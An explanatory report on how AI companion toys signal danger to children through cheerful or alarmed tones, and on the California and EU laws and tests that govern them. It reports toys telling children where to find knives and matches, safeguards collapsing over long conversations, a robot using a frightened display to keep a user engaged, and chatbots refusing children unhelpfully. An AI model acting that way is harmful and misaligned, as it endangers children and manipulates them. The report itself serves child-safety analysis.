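Whether this mistake changes what she does depends on what she could gain or lose. Suppose she gains one point from a safe jump and loses four from an injury. If the chance of injury is p, a jump gains her (1 − p) − 4p points on average, which is positive only when p is below 20%. She should jump at 9% and climb down at 29%, so the companion's voice has led her to the wrong choice.

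Over the 1,000 jumps, relying on her father's cheerfulness would earn her 390 points, which is 630 for the safe landings minus 240 for the 60 injuries. Relying on the companion's cheerfulness in the same way would lose her 415 points. Climbing down every time would score zero, so she would do better to do that than to rely on the companion.

She could make this mistake even if she trusted the toy less than she trusts her father. Suppose she suspects the toy is too cheerful, and guesses that it would sound happy before half of harmful jumps and 90% of safe ones. She would then estimate a 19% chance of harm and still jump.

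### Can children learn what a cheerful voice is worth?

The companion would do no harm if the girl knew it was cheerful about nearly everything. Children can learn this about people. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise* (Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues, 2018), 40 children aged four and five traced two shapes, and the experimenter hid the tracings in envelopes. The children then watched videos of two teachers judging another child's work. One praised all six tracings, while the other praised only the three good ones. The experimenter then told the children that each teacher had praised one of their own hidden tracings, and 72.5% thought the choosier teacher's pick was their better one.

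In a further experiment, both teachers praised three of six tracings, but one praised the good ones and the other praised the bad ones. Of 23 four-year-olds, 74% relied on the teacher whose praise had matched the quality of the work. Both teachers praised equally often, so the children were not just following whoever gave less praise.

However, the children could see for themselves which tracings were good. Asaba and colleagues cite earlier work in which children couldn't check and tended to believe whoever was nice. A girl with a cheerful toy is more like those children, because she rarely finds out how dangerous a jump was. She may still start to doubt what the toy says about jumping off a wall if it calls every drawing amazing, but nobody seems to have tested whether children apply what they learn from a companion's praise to its signals about danger.

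Children also don't always disregard a person whose past emotions didn't fit the situation. In *Are You Really Sad?* (Chiarella and Poulin‐Dubois, 2018), 18-month-olds watched a woman look sad after receiving an object. Some saw her receive the wrong object for what she wanted to do, so her sadness made sense, while others saw her receive the right one. The babies who saw the misplaced sadness were later more likely to trust her negative expression.

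### When the companion is always alarmed

A manufacturer worried that its companion will sound cheerful when a child is in danger might make it sound alarmed more often. For example, the girl might be on a lower wall, where she has a 10% chance of getting hurt. The companion sounds alarmed in 95% of dangerous cases and 70% of safe ones, while her father looks alarmed in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones.

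| Who is alarmed | Before a harmful jump | Before a safe jump | Chance of injury, given alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 80 in 170, or 47% |
| Companion | 95 of 100 | 630 of 900 | 95 in 725, or 13% |

When the companion shows alarm, the risk is 13%, only slightly above the overall 10%, and the jump is still worthwhile. If the girl interprets the alarm like her father's, she will think the risk is 47% and climb down. Over 1,000 possible jumps, she would avoid 95 injuries but miss 630 safe jumps, leaving her 250 points worse off than if she had ignored the companion and always jumped. The companion would still look safer than her father in a test that included only dangerous jumps, because it misses fewer of them.

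The strength of a companion's alarm has to reflect how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is, so a companion can show alarm even when an injury is unlikely. If the harm would be k times as great as the benefit of the activity, the child should go ahead only when the chance of harm is below 1 ÷ (1 + k). If a sprained ankle is four times as bad as jumping is fun, the limit is 20%. For running across a road, where the harm might be 999 times as great as the benefit, the limit is 0.1%.

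### What too much caution costs

The one point for a safe jump represents the benefits of risky play, which is exciting free play in which a child might get hurt, such as climbing trees. *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 74 studies of such play. Children who did more of it, or had places that encouraged it, generally did better in physical activity, wellbeing, social skills and handling risk. Rough-and-tumble play was an exception, with mixed results and a link to aggression.

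This evidence supports letting children take some risks, but it can't show how much a child gains from a particular jump. Ramsden and colleagues rated only 24% of the studies as high quality. Most of the studies that measured outcomes did so at a single point in time, so their results may only reflect that confident, healthy children climb more trees. In one experiment, a programme of risky play improved children's scores on a computer test of spotting risks, but not how they handled risks in the playground.

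Only one of the studies analyzed injuries statistically. It found that among 862 preschoolers, those who tried more kinds of risky play got hurt more often, though the difference was small for children with good self-control. Ramsden and colleagues suggest that minor injuries may teach children to avoid serious ones, but no study has followed children long enough to find out.

Warnings can also do harm. In *Healthy childhood development through outdoor risky play*, a statement for the Canadian Paediatric Society, Beaulieu and Beno (2024) warn that phrases such as "Be careful" and "Not too high", repeated over time, can convey fear when there is little or no danger. Children may come to hear them as "You don't think I can do it", and lose confidence in their own skills. The paediatricians offer this as advice and describe no experiment that tested it. If they are right, a toy could do the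 same harm faster than a parent, because it can repeat the warnings all day.

People may eventually stop responding to constant alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains why so many workplace alarms are false. Designers don't want to miss a real emergency, so they set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity. Workers then lose trust in the alarms and respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

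Birds, too, respond less to repeated alarms when there is no danger. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers played eight alarm calls to Australian magpies. When there was no snake, the birds spent 59% of their time on the lookout after the first call and 9% after the last. When there was a snake, they spent 72% of their time on the lookout after the first call and 56% after the last.

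The evidence on people is less consistent. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies found that drivers complied less with warning systems that gave more false alarms, while others found little difference. These drivers were adults, and a child might keep responding to a toy's false alarms for longer or start ignoring them sooner.

Even a calibrated alarm will often seem false. In the example, the girl would land safely 53% of the time when her father looks alarmed. If she jumps anyway and nothing happens, she may decide that he worries too much. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the same problem in the workplace, where people heed warnings less as they keep taking a risk without getting hurt.

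### One wall, different children

The same climb can be easy for one child and dangerous for another. One study that Ramsden and colleagues reviewed describes two Irish children in a tree. Aoife, aged eight, stepped onto the lowest branch and called it scary and exciting. Dan, a year younger, climbed to the top and said, "it's so easy". A toy that based its signals on age would have encouraged the wrong child. As on the New York slopes, a badly matched signal would do the most harm near the limit of a child's ability.

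Play researchers distinguish a risk, which the child can recognise and weigh up, from a hazard, which she can't recognise or manage. For a seven-year-old, the height of the wall is probably a risk, while the moss on top may be a hazard. If she is a good climber, a calibrated companion would say little about the height but would warn her about the moss without being asked. Once she knows that moss is slippery, the companion could let her judge that danger herself too.

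Hospitals have tried fitting alarms to individual patients. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers using default settings with 15 using settings adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to more of them. A companion could similarly learn what a child can already do, from a parent or from past conversations, and adjust its signals to match. The manufacturer would then have to collect more information about the child, and the toy would need to adjust again as she grew.

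### What should a companion say about a wall it can't see?

A companion can recognize some dangers from a child's words alone. If a child asks about touching a coin to the prongs of a plug, the companion should sound serious, because that is dangerous for everybody. But if a child asks "Should I jump off the wall?", a toy without a camera can't tell a low wall from a high one, so it is equally likely to sound cheerful in both cases. Its cheerfulness is then no evidence of how dangerous the jump is (the likelihood ratio is 1), and the only calibrated signal is one that leaves the child's estimate of the danger unchanged.

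The toy would plainly say something like "I can't see the wall from here" in a neutral, interested voice. A worried voice would also be wrong, because the child might hear it as fear of the wall rather than uncertainty about what the toy can see.

The companion can then ask questions. Suppose that girls say "It's taller than me" about 60% of the walls that would hurt them and 15% of the walls that wouldn't. That answer has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it would raise the chance of injury from 30% to 63%, giving the toy good reason to sound concerned. The toy would learn more about the danger from that answer than the girl could learn from any tone of voice. Beaulieu and Beno suggest questions that would work well here, such as "How will you … get down". They wrote the questions to help parents draw a child's attention to her situation, but a toy could also use the answers.

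But a child can't report moss she hasn't noticed, so the companion's questions can't replace someone who can look. For anything more than a low wall, the companion should also suggest fetching an adult.

A companion does not necessarily lose credibility by admitting uncertainty. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcano warnings, cites evidence that forecasters can remain credible despite mistakes if they are open about uncertainty. People lose faith fastest when they treat each alert as a yes-or-no prediction, so the researchers recommend describing levels of risk instead. A toy's voice can also convey levels, from mild interest to real urgency. Experiments are needed to find out whether young children can tell the toy's uncertainty from its concern.

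When a spoken warning is justified, it should not rely mainly on fear. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* describes a review which found that moderate fear persuades people best, but that telling them what to do and assuring them that they can do it matters more. Saying "Sit down and slide off on your tummy" may therefore help the girl more than a gasp.

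### An attempt to train the balance

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DINOCOMPANION*, tried to build this kind of trade-off into a companion's training. DinoCompanion is a dinosaur-shaped robot with a camera, designed for children aged 2 to 10. The researchers collected recordings of 128 children with their caregivers. Annotators rated how good possible responses were, from 1 to 7, and how risky they were, from 0 to 4. In training, each reply earns this score:

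Score = preference − weight × (1 + uncertainty) × risk

The uncertainty is how much the model's predictions vary when it assesses the same case several times. The more they vary, the larger the penalty for a risky reply. Another term stops the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose a cheerful reply to the girl has invented ratings of 6 for preference and 3 for risk, while a cautious one has 4 and 0.5. With the researchers' starting weight of 0.45 and no uncertainty, the cheerful reply scores 4.65 and the cautious one 3.78, so training favours the cheerful reply. If the uncertainty is 1, the scores become 3.30 and 3.55, and training favours the cautious one. In this way, the formula could make a companion more careful about a wall it can't see.

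DinoCompanion also replaces any reply whose predicted risk is above a set limit with a refusal.

| Risk limit | Replies refused | High-risk replies that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 4% | 3.1% |

Wang and colleagues recommend the middle setting. They found that a stricter limit let fewer bad replies through but led to more refusals, the same trade-off as with any alarm.

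The robot averaged 57% on the researchers' own test of emotional support, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 53% and behind human experts at 72%. But its score for detecting risk was 69.7%, down from 78.0% for the model it was built from, before the training. The risk penalty evidently kept that score from falling further, since the researchers report that risk detection collapsed when they removed the penalty, although the average rose to 60%.

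"Risk" here refers to threats to a child's confidence and attachment, such as an adult telling her that she is playing wrongly, rather than physical danger. A reply that encouraged her to jump might even score well, because one of the researchers' measures rewards encouraging a child to explore.

New ratings from injury specialists could fix that, but the formula would still score each reply separately, while calibration depends on how the companion's signals differ between danger and safety. A robot that was mildly cautious about everything could score well without helping a child tell the two apart. The uncertainty also affects only which reply the robot picks, and the formula doesn't require the robot to let the child know that it is unsure.

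### How to score a product

A tester could start with pairs of scenes that differ in one important fact, such as whether the girl would land on grass or paving stones. Some scenes should give the companion that fact, through the child's words or a camera, and others should withhold it. In most published toy tests, testers have asked about dangerous things, so the results can't show how the same toy sounds when there is no danger.

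The tester needs an estimate of the true risk in each scene. Injury records can't provide one because they leave out the jumps that ended well. Beaulieu and Beno report that tree climbing accounts for 195 of every 100,000 records in a Canadian injury database and soccer for about 4,300, but that may be only because more children play soccer. Even the effect of height is uncertain. One review linked falls from playground equipment higher than 1.5 metres to more fractures, while a study in New Zealand found no such link.

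It would be better to have children jump from a low, adjustable platform onto thick mats and record how often they lose their balance at each height. Injury specialists could then estimate how many of those falls would cause harm on a hard surface.

The tester would present each scene to the companion many times, in different words and at different points in a conversation. People who didn't know the scene would rate each reply as cheerful, neutral or alarmed. Some should hear the replies with the words muffled, so that they rate only the tone. The tester could then calculate how often each signal appears in dangerous and safe scenes. With 100 scenes of each kind, it would be easy to tell the invented companion's 90% from the father's 20%, but hard to tell 90% from 95%.

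The tester should report results for several cut-offs, because alarm can be mild or strong. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* does this for a sensor that detects patients getting out of bed. A sensitive setting detected 94% of the movements with 4.0 false alarms an hour, while a stricter one detected 87% with 0.7.

Finally, children would look at pictures of the scenes, so nobody would have to jump, and point to how likely they thought an injury was before and after hearing the companion. The tester could score their answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting an injury as 1 and a safe landing as 0. A lower score means the estimates were more accurate.

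On the first wall, a girl who always said 30% would score 0.21. If she listened to her father and interpreted him correctly, she would score 0.11. If she listened to the companion and interpreted it as she would her father, she would score 0.25, so the companion would have made her a worse judge of danger.

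## Which design rules are proposed or required, and what evidence supports them?

California's governor signed two laws on AI companions on 10 September 2026, as part of a package that also restricts teenagers' use of social media, according to LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). A company could probably follow all of the state's new rules on companions and still offer a companion that sounds as pleased about a balcony as about a kerb, regardless of the difference in danger.

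The first is Adam's Law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces in full. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations, however the company markets them. It has some exceptions, such as customer-service bots. It protects everyone under 18, and most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027.

The second law, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling toys for under-16s that contain a companion chatbot. It expires on 1 January 2031. The text gives no starting date, but California laws usually take effect on the first day of the following year, which would make this a four-year ban.

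The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if this distorts the person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Under separate EU guidelines, online platforms should assess a chatbot's risks before offering it to minors and make the chatbot easy to turn off, according to Chambers' *EU's digital shield*.

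| Law or guidelines | What they mainly control | Do they reach emotional tone? |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law (California) | Content, disclosure and time limits | Partly, through rules on praise and on discouraging breaks |
| SB 867 (California) | Access to toys | No |
| AI Act's ban on exploiting age (EU) | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Only if the tone contributes to that harm |
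| Platform guidelines (EU) | Access to chatbots on platforms | Not directly |

Other American states have concentrated on the worst content. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, listed eight enacted chatbot laws in May 2026, including an earlier one from California. Six dealt only with extreme harms, and the other two restricted manipulative features.

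### Do not claim to have feelings

Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from telling a child that it is conscious, human or capable of emotion. The companion also may not claim that a special relationship lets it understand the child. Neugnot-Cerioli reports strong support for a similar rule at a two-day workshop on teenagers and AI attended by company staff, child-safety groups and researchers.

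Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze (2024) suggest in *Honest machines?* that designers may need to give machines for young children fewer social features, because young children readily treat a machine as a social partner and may therefore trust it too much.

The Chicago lessons suggest that companies would lose little by following the rule, since pupils learned about as much from a robot that said it had no feelings. But honesty may make a companion less appealing, since some children have trusted a robot less and felt less close to it after it said openly that it was a machine. In one such experiment, which Hoehl and colleagues cite, the robot also described its abilities, so it is unclear which disclosure mattered. A company selling friendship would see less trust and closeness as a drawback, but slightly less trust may benefit a child asking about a danger the robot can't see.

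The rule also covers only claims, and most emotional signals are not claims. A toy that says "I'm scared" would probably break it, but one that gasps might not. But a strict reading could prohibit a cartoon panda from saying he is sad in a story, because Adam's Law makes no exception for fiction. Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop could not settle how far fictional characters may go in describing physical sensations, or whether an AI may use phrases such as "I want to help".

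### Do not urge a child to take physical risks

Europe has the clearest rule against AI products that dare children to take risks. The Bundesnetzagentur illustrates the EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age with the example of an AI toy that encourages children to complete risky challenges likely to cause them significant physical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

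Adam's Law forbids companions from encouraging self-harm, alcohol or drug use, disordered eating, or harm to other people. It doesn't list dares and covers them only indirectly, by requiring companies to assess any reasonably foreseeable physical harm to children and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find.

Under this indirect route, an injured child can sue if the company failed to add protective features for the risks it had identified. A family might therefore have a stronger case against a company that had identified dares as a risk than against one that had never considered them, although a public prosecutor could still pursue the second company for a poor risk assessment.

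Specialists have also given physical danger less attention than other risks. Berkane and colleagues report that Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker (2026) list the risks of children's AI companions under five headings: loss of privacy, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and compulsive use. None of these is specifically about physical danger, such as a toy daring a child to jump.

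Few people would defend such a toy, so the rule hardly depends on experiments. The experimental support is limited, because a machine's spoken encouragement clearly increased risk-taking in only one of four balloon studies, and nobody appears to have tested a machine's dares on children.

The line between encouragement and a dare is harder to draw. Risky play seems to be good for children, and a rule against all encouragement would stop a companion from telling a confident climber to try the next branch. The European rule leaves room for such encouragement because it applies only when significant harm is likely. But that threshold may also permit a cheerful answer about jumping off a garden wall, where the most likely injury is a twisted ankle. "Jumping is so much fun!" could fall outside both laws because it doesn't tell a child to do anything.

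### Admit when the companion cannot judge the danger

For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. The researchers showed them invented messages from children in trouble, each with two replies from real chatbots. Several practitioners wanted chatbots to be open about their limits. One suggested the wording "I'm not there. I can't know everything," which would suit the girl's toy well.

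Most of the practitioners also wanted a chatbot to ask questions before it gave advice. Participants in Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop similarly agreed that a chatbot should be cautious when it knows little about a teenager's situation.

None of the California or EU rules described here specifically requires a companion to tell a child that it can't assess a danger. Adam's Law requires periodic reminders, in language a child can understand, that the child is talking to an AI. But hearing "I'm an AI" doesn't teach a seven-year-old that her toy can't see hazards such as moss.

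Some evidence suggests that people do not work out a machine's limits for themselves, even when they think their safety depends on it. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults met a guide robot during what seemed to be a real fire, with an alarm and smoke. Everyone followed the robot, even though half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The experiment does not show whether they would have listened if the robot had said it didn't know the way.

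Admitting a limitation can also become a way to dismiss the child. The practitioners criticised chatbots that refused to answer and offered nothing else. One feared that a lonely child who finally asked for help and got a refusal would conclude that asking was pointless. Another warned that a harsh disclaimer could make a child more anxious. Their cases involved abuse, bullying and mental health, where a refusal can do more harm than it would in response to a question about a garden wall, but the toy should still follow "I can't see the wall" with further help.

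Asking a child questions creates a privacy problem, because she may reveal more than she realises. One practitioner suggested that a chatbot could say what applies at each age and let the child pick, instead of asking how old she is. A toy could similarly say, "If the wall is taller than you, stay still and shout for a grown-up." The child would get useful advice without disclosing anything, though she would have to judge the wall's height correctly.

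### Send the child to an adult

The practitioners thought a chatbot should lead a child towards human help, not replace it. One would put talking to a trusted adult at the top of any list of suggestions. Another expected children to stop reading a long reply after the first paragraph. Children can't skim speech, so a talking toy should probably start with "Let's get your dad." When PIRG's testers asked the teddy bear Kumma about knives, it left the advice to go to an adult until last.

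Adam's Law does not require this advice in ordinary situations. A companion must not discourage a child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult. If a child talks about suicide or self-harm, the company must refer her to a crisis service. If the threat is credible and imminent, the company must also notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a helpline. A toy would not break any of these rules if it never mentioned the girl's father while she stood on the wall.

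In the laboratory, children who worked with a robot often looked to a nearby adult without prompting. At home the adult may be indoors, and researchers have not yet tested whether a toy can get a child to go and find them.

One practitioner objected to a chatbot that told a hungry child to speak to a parent, because the parent's addiction might be the reason there was no food. Companions need to direct a child who may be at risk at home to other help, such as a school counsellor or a helpline. The objection is much weaker for a question about a wall, because almost any nearby adult could help.

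A companion could also alert the parent directly. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) held 26 interviews with parents and experts in developmental psychology, who read extracts from real conversations between young people and AI characters. The parents wanted to hear about many sensitive topics, while the experts preferred to alert them only in a crisis. Parents also tended to see a single remark as high risk, whereas experts looked for patterns over time.

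These conversations were about matters such as romance and emotional support, which develop over weeks. The parents' approach is better suited to physical danger, because a child who says "I'm standing on the garden wall" may jump before there is any pattern to notice. But a parent who got a message every time their child climbed something would soon stop reading the messages.

### Match the tone to the danger and the child's age

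Specialists are least sure about the rule on emotional tone, which would help the girl most. Participants in Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop agreed on firm limits on romance, claims of sentience and pressure to keep talking. They left emotional tone for further research because they could not agree when warmth helps a teenager seek support and when it makes the teenager dependent on the AI.

In one exercise, small groups wrote pairs of replies to a teenager whose best friend was jealous of her other friends. Both replies were meant to give the same practical advice, but in one the AI was warmer, claimed to have gone through the same thing, and asked to hear what happened next. Participants consistently saw the warmer replies as riskier.

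However, the warmer reply in the published example also left out a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult, so the replies differed in more than tone. The judges were adults imagining a teenager's reaction, so the exercise shows what worries specialists. Researchers could repeat it with teenagers to find out whether the worry is justified.

Hoehl and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies that found that children aged four to six care more about whether an informant has been right than about its social characteristics. Younger children show this preference less consistently. A three-year-old may therefore trust a toy with a friendly voice even after it has made several mistakes.

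Hoehl and colleagues suggest giving the toy fewer social features. This would make its voice flatter, but wouldn't make its tone match the actual danger. A flatter voice would be an improvement for a toy that can't see the wall outlet. But a child about to touch a coin to the prongs of a plug might respond faster to an urgent voice, so a flatter one would be worse in that case.

The legal rule closest to calibration is a clause in Adam's Law against praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". Both concern proportion, but the clause covers only praise and flattery. A companion might break it by calling the girl the bravest person in the world for standing on a wall, but would not break it by saying that jumping was fun or by expressing panic about a kerb.

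The evidence for matching a companion's tone to the danger is indirect. It comes mainly from the slope and balloon experiments, which suggest that a misplaced signal can make a risk seem smaller or larger than it is. Nobody seems to have compared a companion whose tone matches the danger with one that is always cheerful.

Enforcement would be difficult too. An inspector can search a transcript for the word "knife", but to decide whether a voice was too cheerful for the danger described, she would need an estimate of that danger and several people to rate the recording. Many parents might also object to the records a companion would have to keep in order to adjust its tone to their child.

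### Do not use emotion to keep the child talking

Regulators can judge emotional pressure more easily because they don't have to measure a danger first. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop companions from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. When a tester asked to leave, the robot Miko 3 gave a frightened display that would probably break this rule even without words. This provision seems more likely than any other in the law to cover a facial expression or tone of voice.

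The law also requires push notifications to be off by default and restricts requests for purchases that a companion presents as necessary to keep the relationship going. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would have barred services from using emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions.

Neugnot-Cerioli lists engagement traps among the practices the workshop wanted to rule out for everyone under 18. The campaign group 5Rights has pressed the same point in Europe. In *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, 5Rights welcomes the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act for recognising the risks of addictive design. According to 5Rights, the guidelines also single out chatbots that mimic human interaction as particularly harmful to children, because children may become emotionally dependent on them.

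There is little direct evidence that such pressure works on children. The testers who saw Miko's frightened face were adults, and no published experiment appears to have measured whether a toy's sadness keeps a child playing. It is plausible that a child might play a little longer to cheer up her toy, since children in the bead game nearly always replaced a bead that made the robot look sad.

Companies need to distinguish between letting a child continue a conversation and making her feel guilty about leaving. The line between ordinary warmth and pressure can be unclear, but a rule against making children feel guilty is easier to apply than one against emotional language in general. "Bye, that was fun!", for example, is warm but puts no pressure on anyone. One practitioner interviewed by Cha and colleagues praised a chatbot for leaving open the option to keep talking, which an upset child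 may need. The parents and experts in the study by Yu and colleagues preferred "soft stops" to abrupt refusals when a conversation became risky.

### Keep safeguards working in long conversations

In California, Adam's Law limits children by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day with a company's AI companions. Only a parent can change these limits.

The time limit may be too long. PIRG's testers saw Kumma's safeguards fail within an hour, so a companion's safeguards could fail before a child reaches the limit. Time is also a rough measure, because the amount of text probably matters more. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots often failed within 20 exchanges.

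Adam's Law also requires a companion's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default. This keeps a dangerous game from carrying over from one day to the next, but it also keeps the companion from noticing that a child has mentioned hurting herself three times in a week. The experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed looked for this kind of repetition. The law doesn't count information necessary for a child's safety as memory, so a companion could perhaps remember that a girl has a broken wrist and shouldn't be climbing.

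For users aged 16 and over, a company may turn memory on by default only if it has controls to stop its safety measures from weakening, which can include limits on long conversations. This rule is the law's most direct response to failing safeguards, but a ten-year-old whose game drifts towards a balcony within an hour gets no equivalent protection.

California could also be without compulsory break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027. A 2025 state law required companies to remind minors to take breaks, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) explains. Adam's Law deletes the older law's special protections for minors and replaces them with its own, but only the replacements are delayed until July 2027.

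A rule based on how clearly a companion warns children would fit the problem better than one based on time spent using it. For example, a tester could ask about jumping off a balcony at the start of a conversation and again after 50 minutes of play, and the company would have to show that the second warning was as clear as the first. The evidence that safeguards weaken over long conversations is good enough to justify this test, although the best examples involve sexual content rather than physical danger.

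### Test with children before sale

Adam's Law will require companies to assess a new companion's risks before releasing it to children in California, but they won't have to involve children in the assessment. A company can rely entirely on publicly available tests if it justifies that decision. Companies have to include children only in interface tests, which check that families can find and use the safety features. The first interface test is due by January 2028, which may be long after the companion's release.

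The first independent audits are due by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers many of the smaller companies that make companions.

The EU's new toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health as well as physical dangers before they sell a toy. The regulation does not set a test for emotional tone.

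Hoehl and colleagues want researchers to test the same design features with infants, older children and adults, because features that are harmless at one age may mislead at another. Cha and colleagues criticise existing safety tests for using invented messages that sound like an adult trying to trick a chatbot. Real children are less predictable, so a test written by adults can easily miss what they do.

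Testing with children has its own limits. Researchers usually need a parent's consent, and Cha and colleagues point out that the children at highest risk are the least likely to take part. Children may also withhold sensitive information if they doubt that researchers will keep it private. Neugnot-Cerioli notes that chatbots can change substantially within months, so a company may update the model before a careful study is finished.

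Donated conversations could fill part of the gap. Yu and colleagues drew their extracts from 253 conversations that 11 people aged 13 to 21 had given to researchers. These conversations show what young people say in private, and a company could replay them to each new version of its model. But they can't show how a child would have responded if the model had replied differently, and none came from a child under 13.

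Safe tests, such as those with pictures or a balance beam, would reveal common mistakes in a toy's signals but could miss rare ones. Companies would therefore still need to collect reports of problems after the toy is sold. Adam's Law requires a public way to report incidents.

### Should governments ban AI toys or improve them?

The sponsor of California's toy ban says in *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, that the pause will allow time to develop safety regulations. The Senate first approved a version covering toys for under-18s, but the final law covers toys for under-16s. New York's legislature has also passed a pause on companion chatbots in toys, according to Public Citizen.

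The record of existing toys gives the ban's supporters a strong argument. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites toys that told children how to find knives and matches at home. PIRG found similar faults in newer toys a year later, so some companies sold unsafe products even after being warned.

The case for waiting until 2031 is strongest for children under about seven. They readily treat a machine as a social partner, and they can't look up whether its advice was right. This age group also has the least safety evidence. California's Senate Judiciary Committee says the full effects of children turning to AI in place of human connection are unknown. If talking toys turn out to be safe, a four-year-old who went without one until 2031 will have missed very little.

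The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the bill is too broad. The free-market think tank shares the aim of protecting minors, but says a ban would deny children useful technology and discourage companies from investing and collaborating on it. The reading sessions and lessons with robots offer some evidence of benefits. But the children were at least eight, and researchers had designed the sessions for a specific purpose, so the results are weak evidence that a four-year-old would benefit from a chatbot toy at home.

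The ban may not cover robots like those. It defines a toy as a product for use in play, so a robot sold for reading practice could fall outside it. Families can also keep talking toys they already own, because the ban applies to makers and sellers.

A more serious weakness is that children can have the same conversation on another device. A girl who can't have a talking bear might use a chatbot on her mother's phone. Adam's Law would apply to many of these apps, but it would not keep her from using them.

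Smart speakers may not be covered by either law, because the definition of a companion chatbot excludes voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. That exclusion makes sense if the concern is attachment, but advice can be deadly without stirring any emotion, as Alexa's coin challenge could have been.

Better design therefore matters most for older children, who already use general chatbots and would keep using them after a toy ban. For younger children, a pause in sales is easier to defend if someone uses the time to develop safety standards. The law does not require any agency to do this, and it does not set the conditions a toy must meet to be sold again.

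The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept children from using AI companions that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or take part in sexually explicit conversations, but the governor vetoed it. Lawmakers could propose a similar rule for toys that also covers physical danger. Before putting a toy back on sale, its manufacturer would then have to show that children who heard it talk about walls, roads and matches judged the dangers at least as well as children who hadn't.
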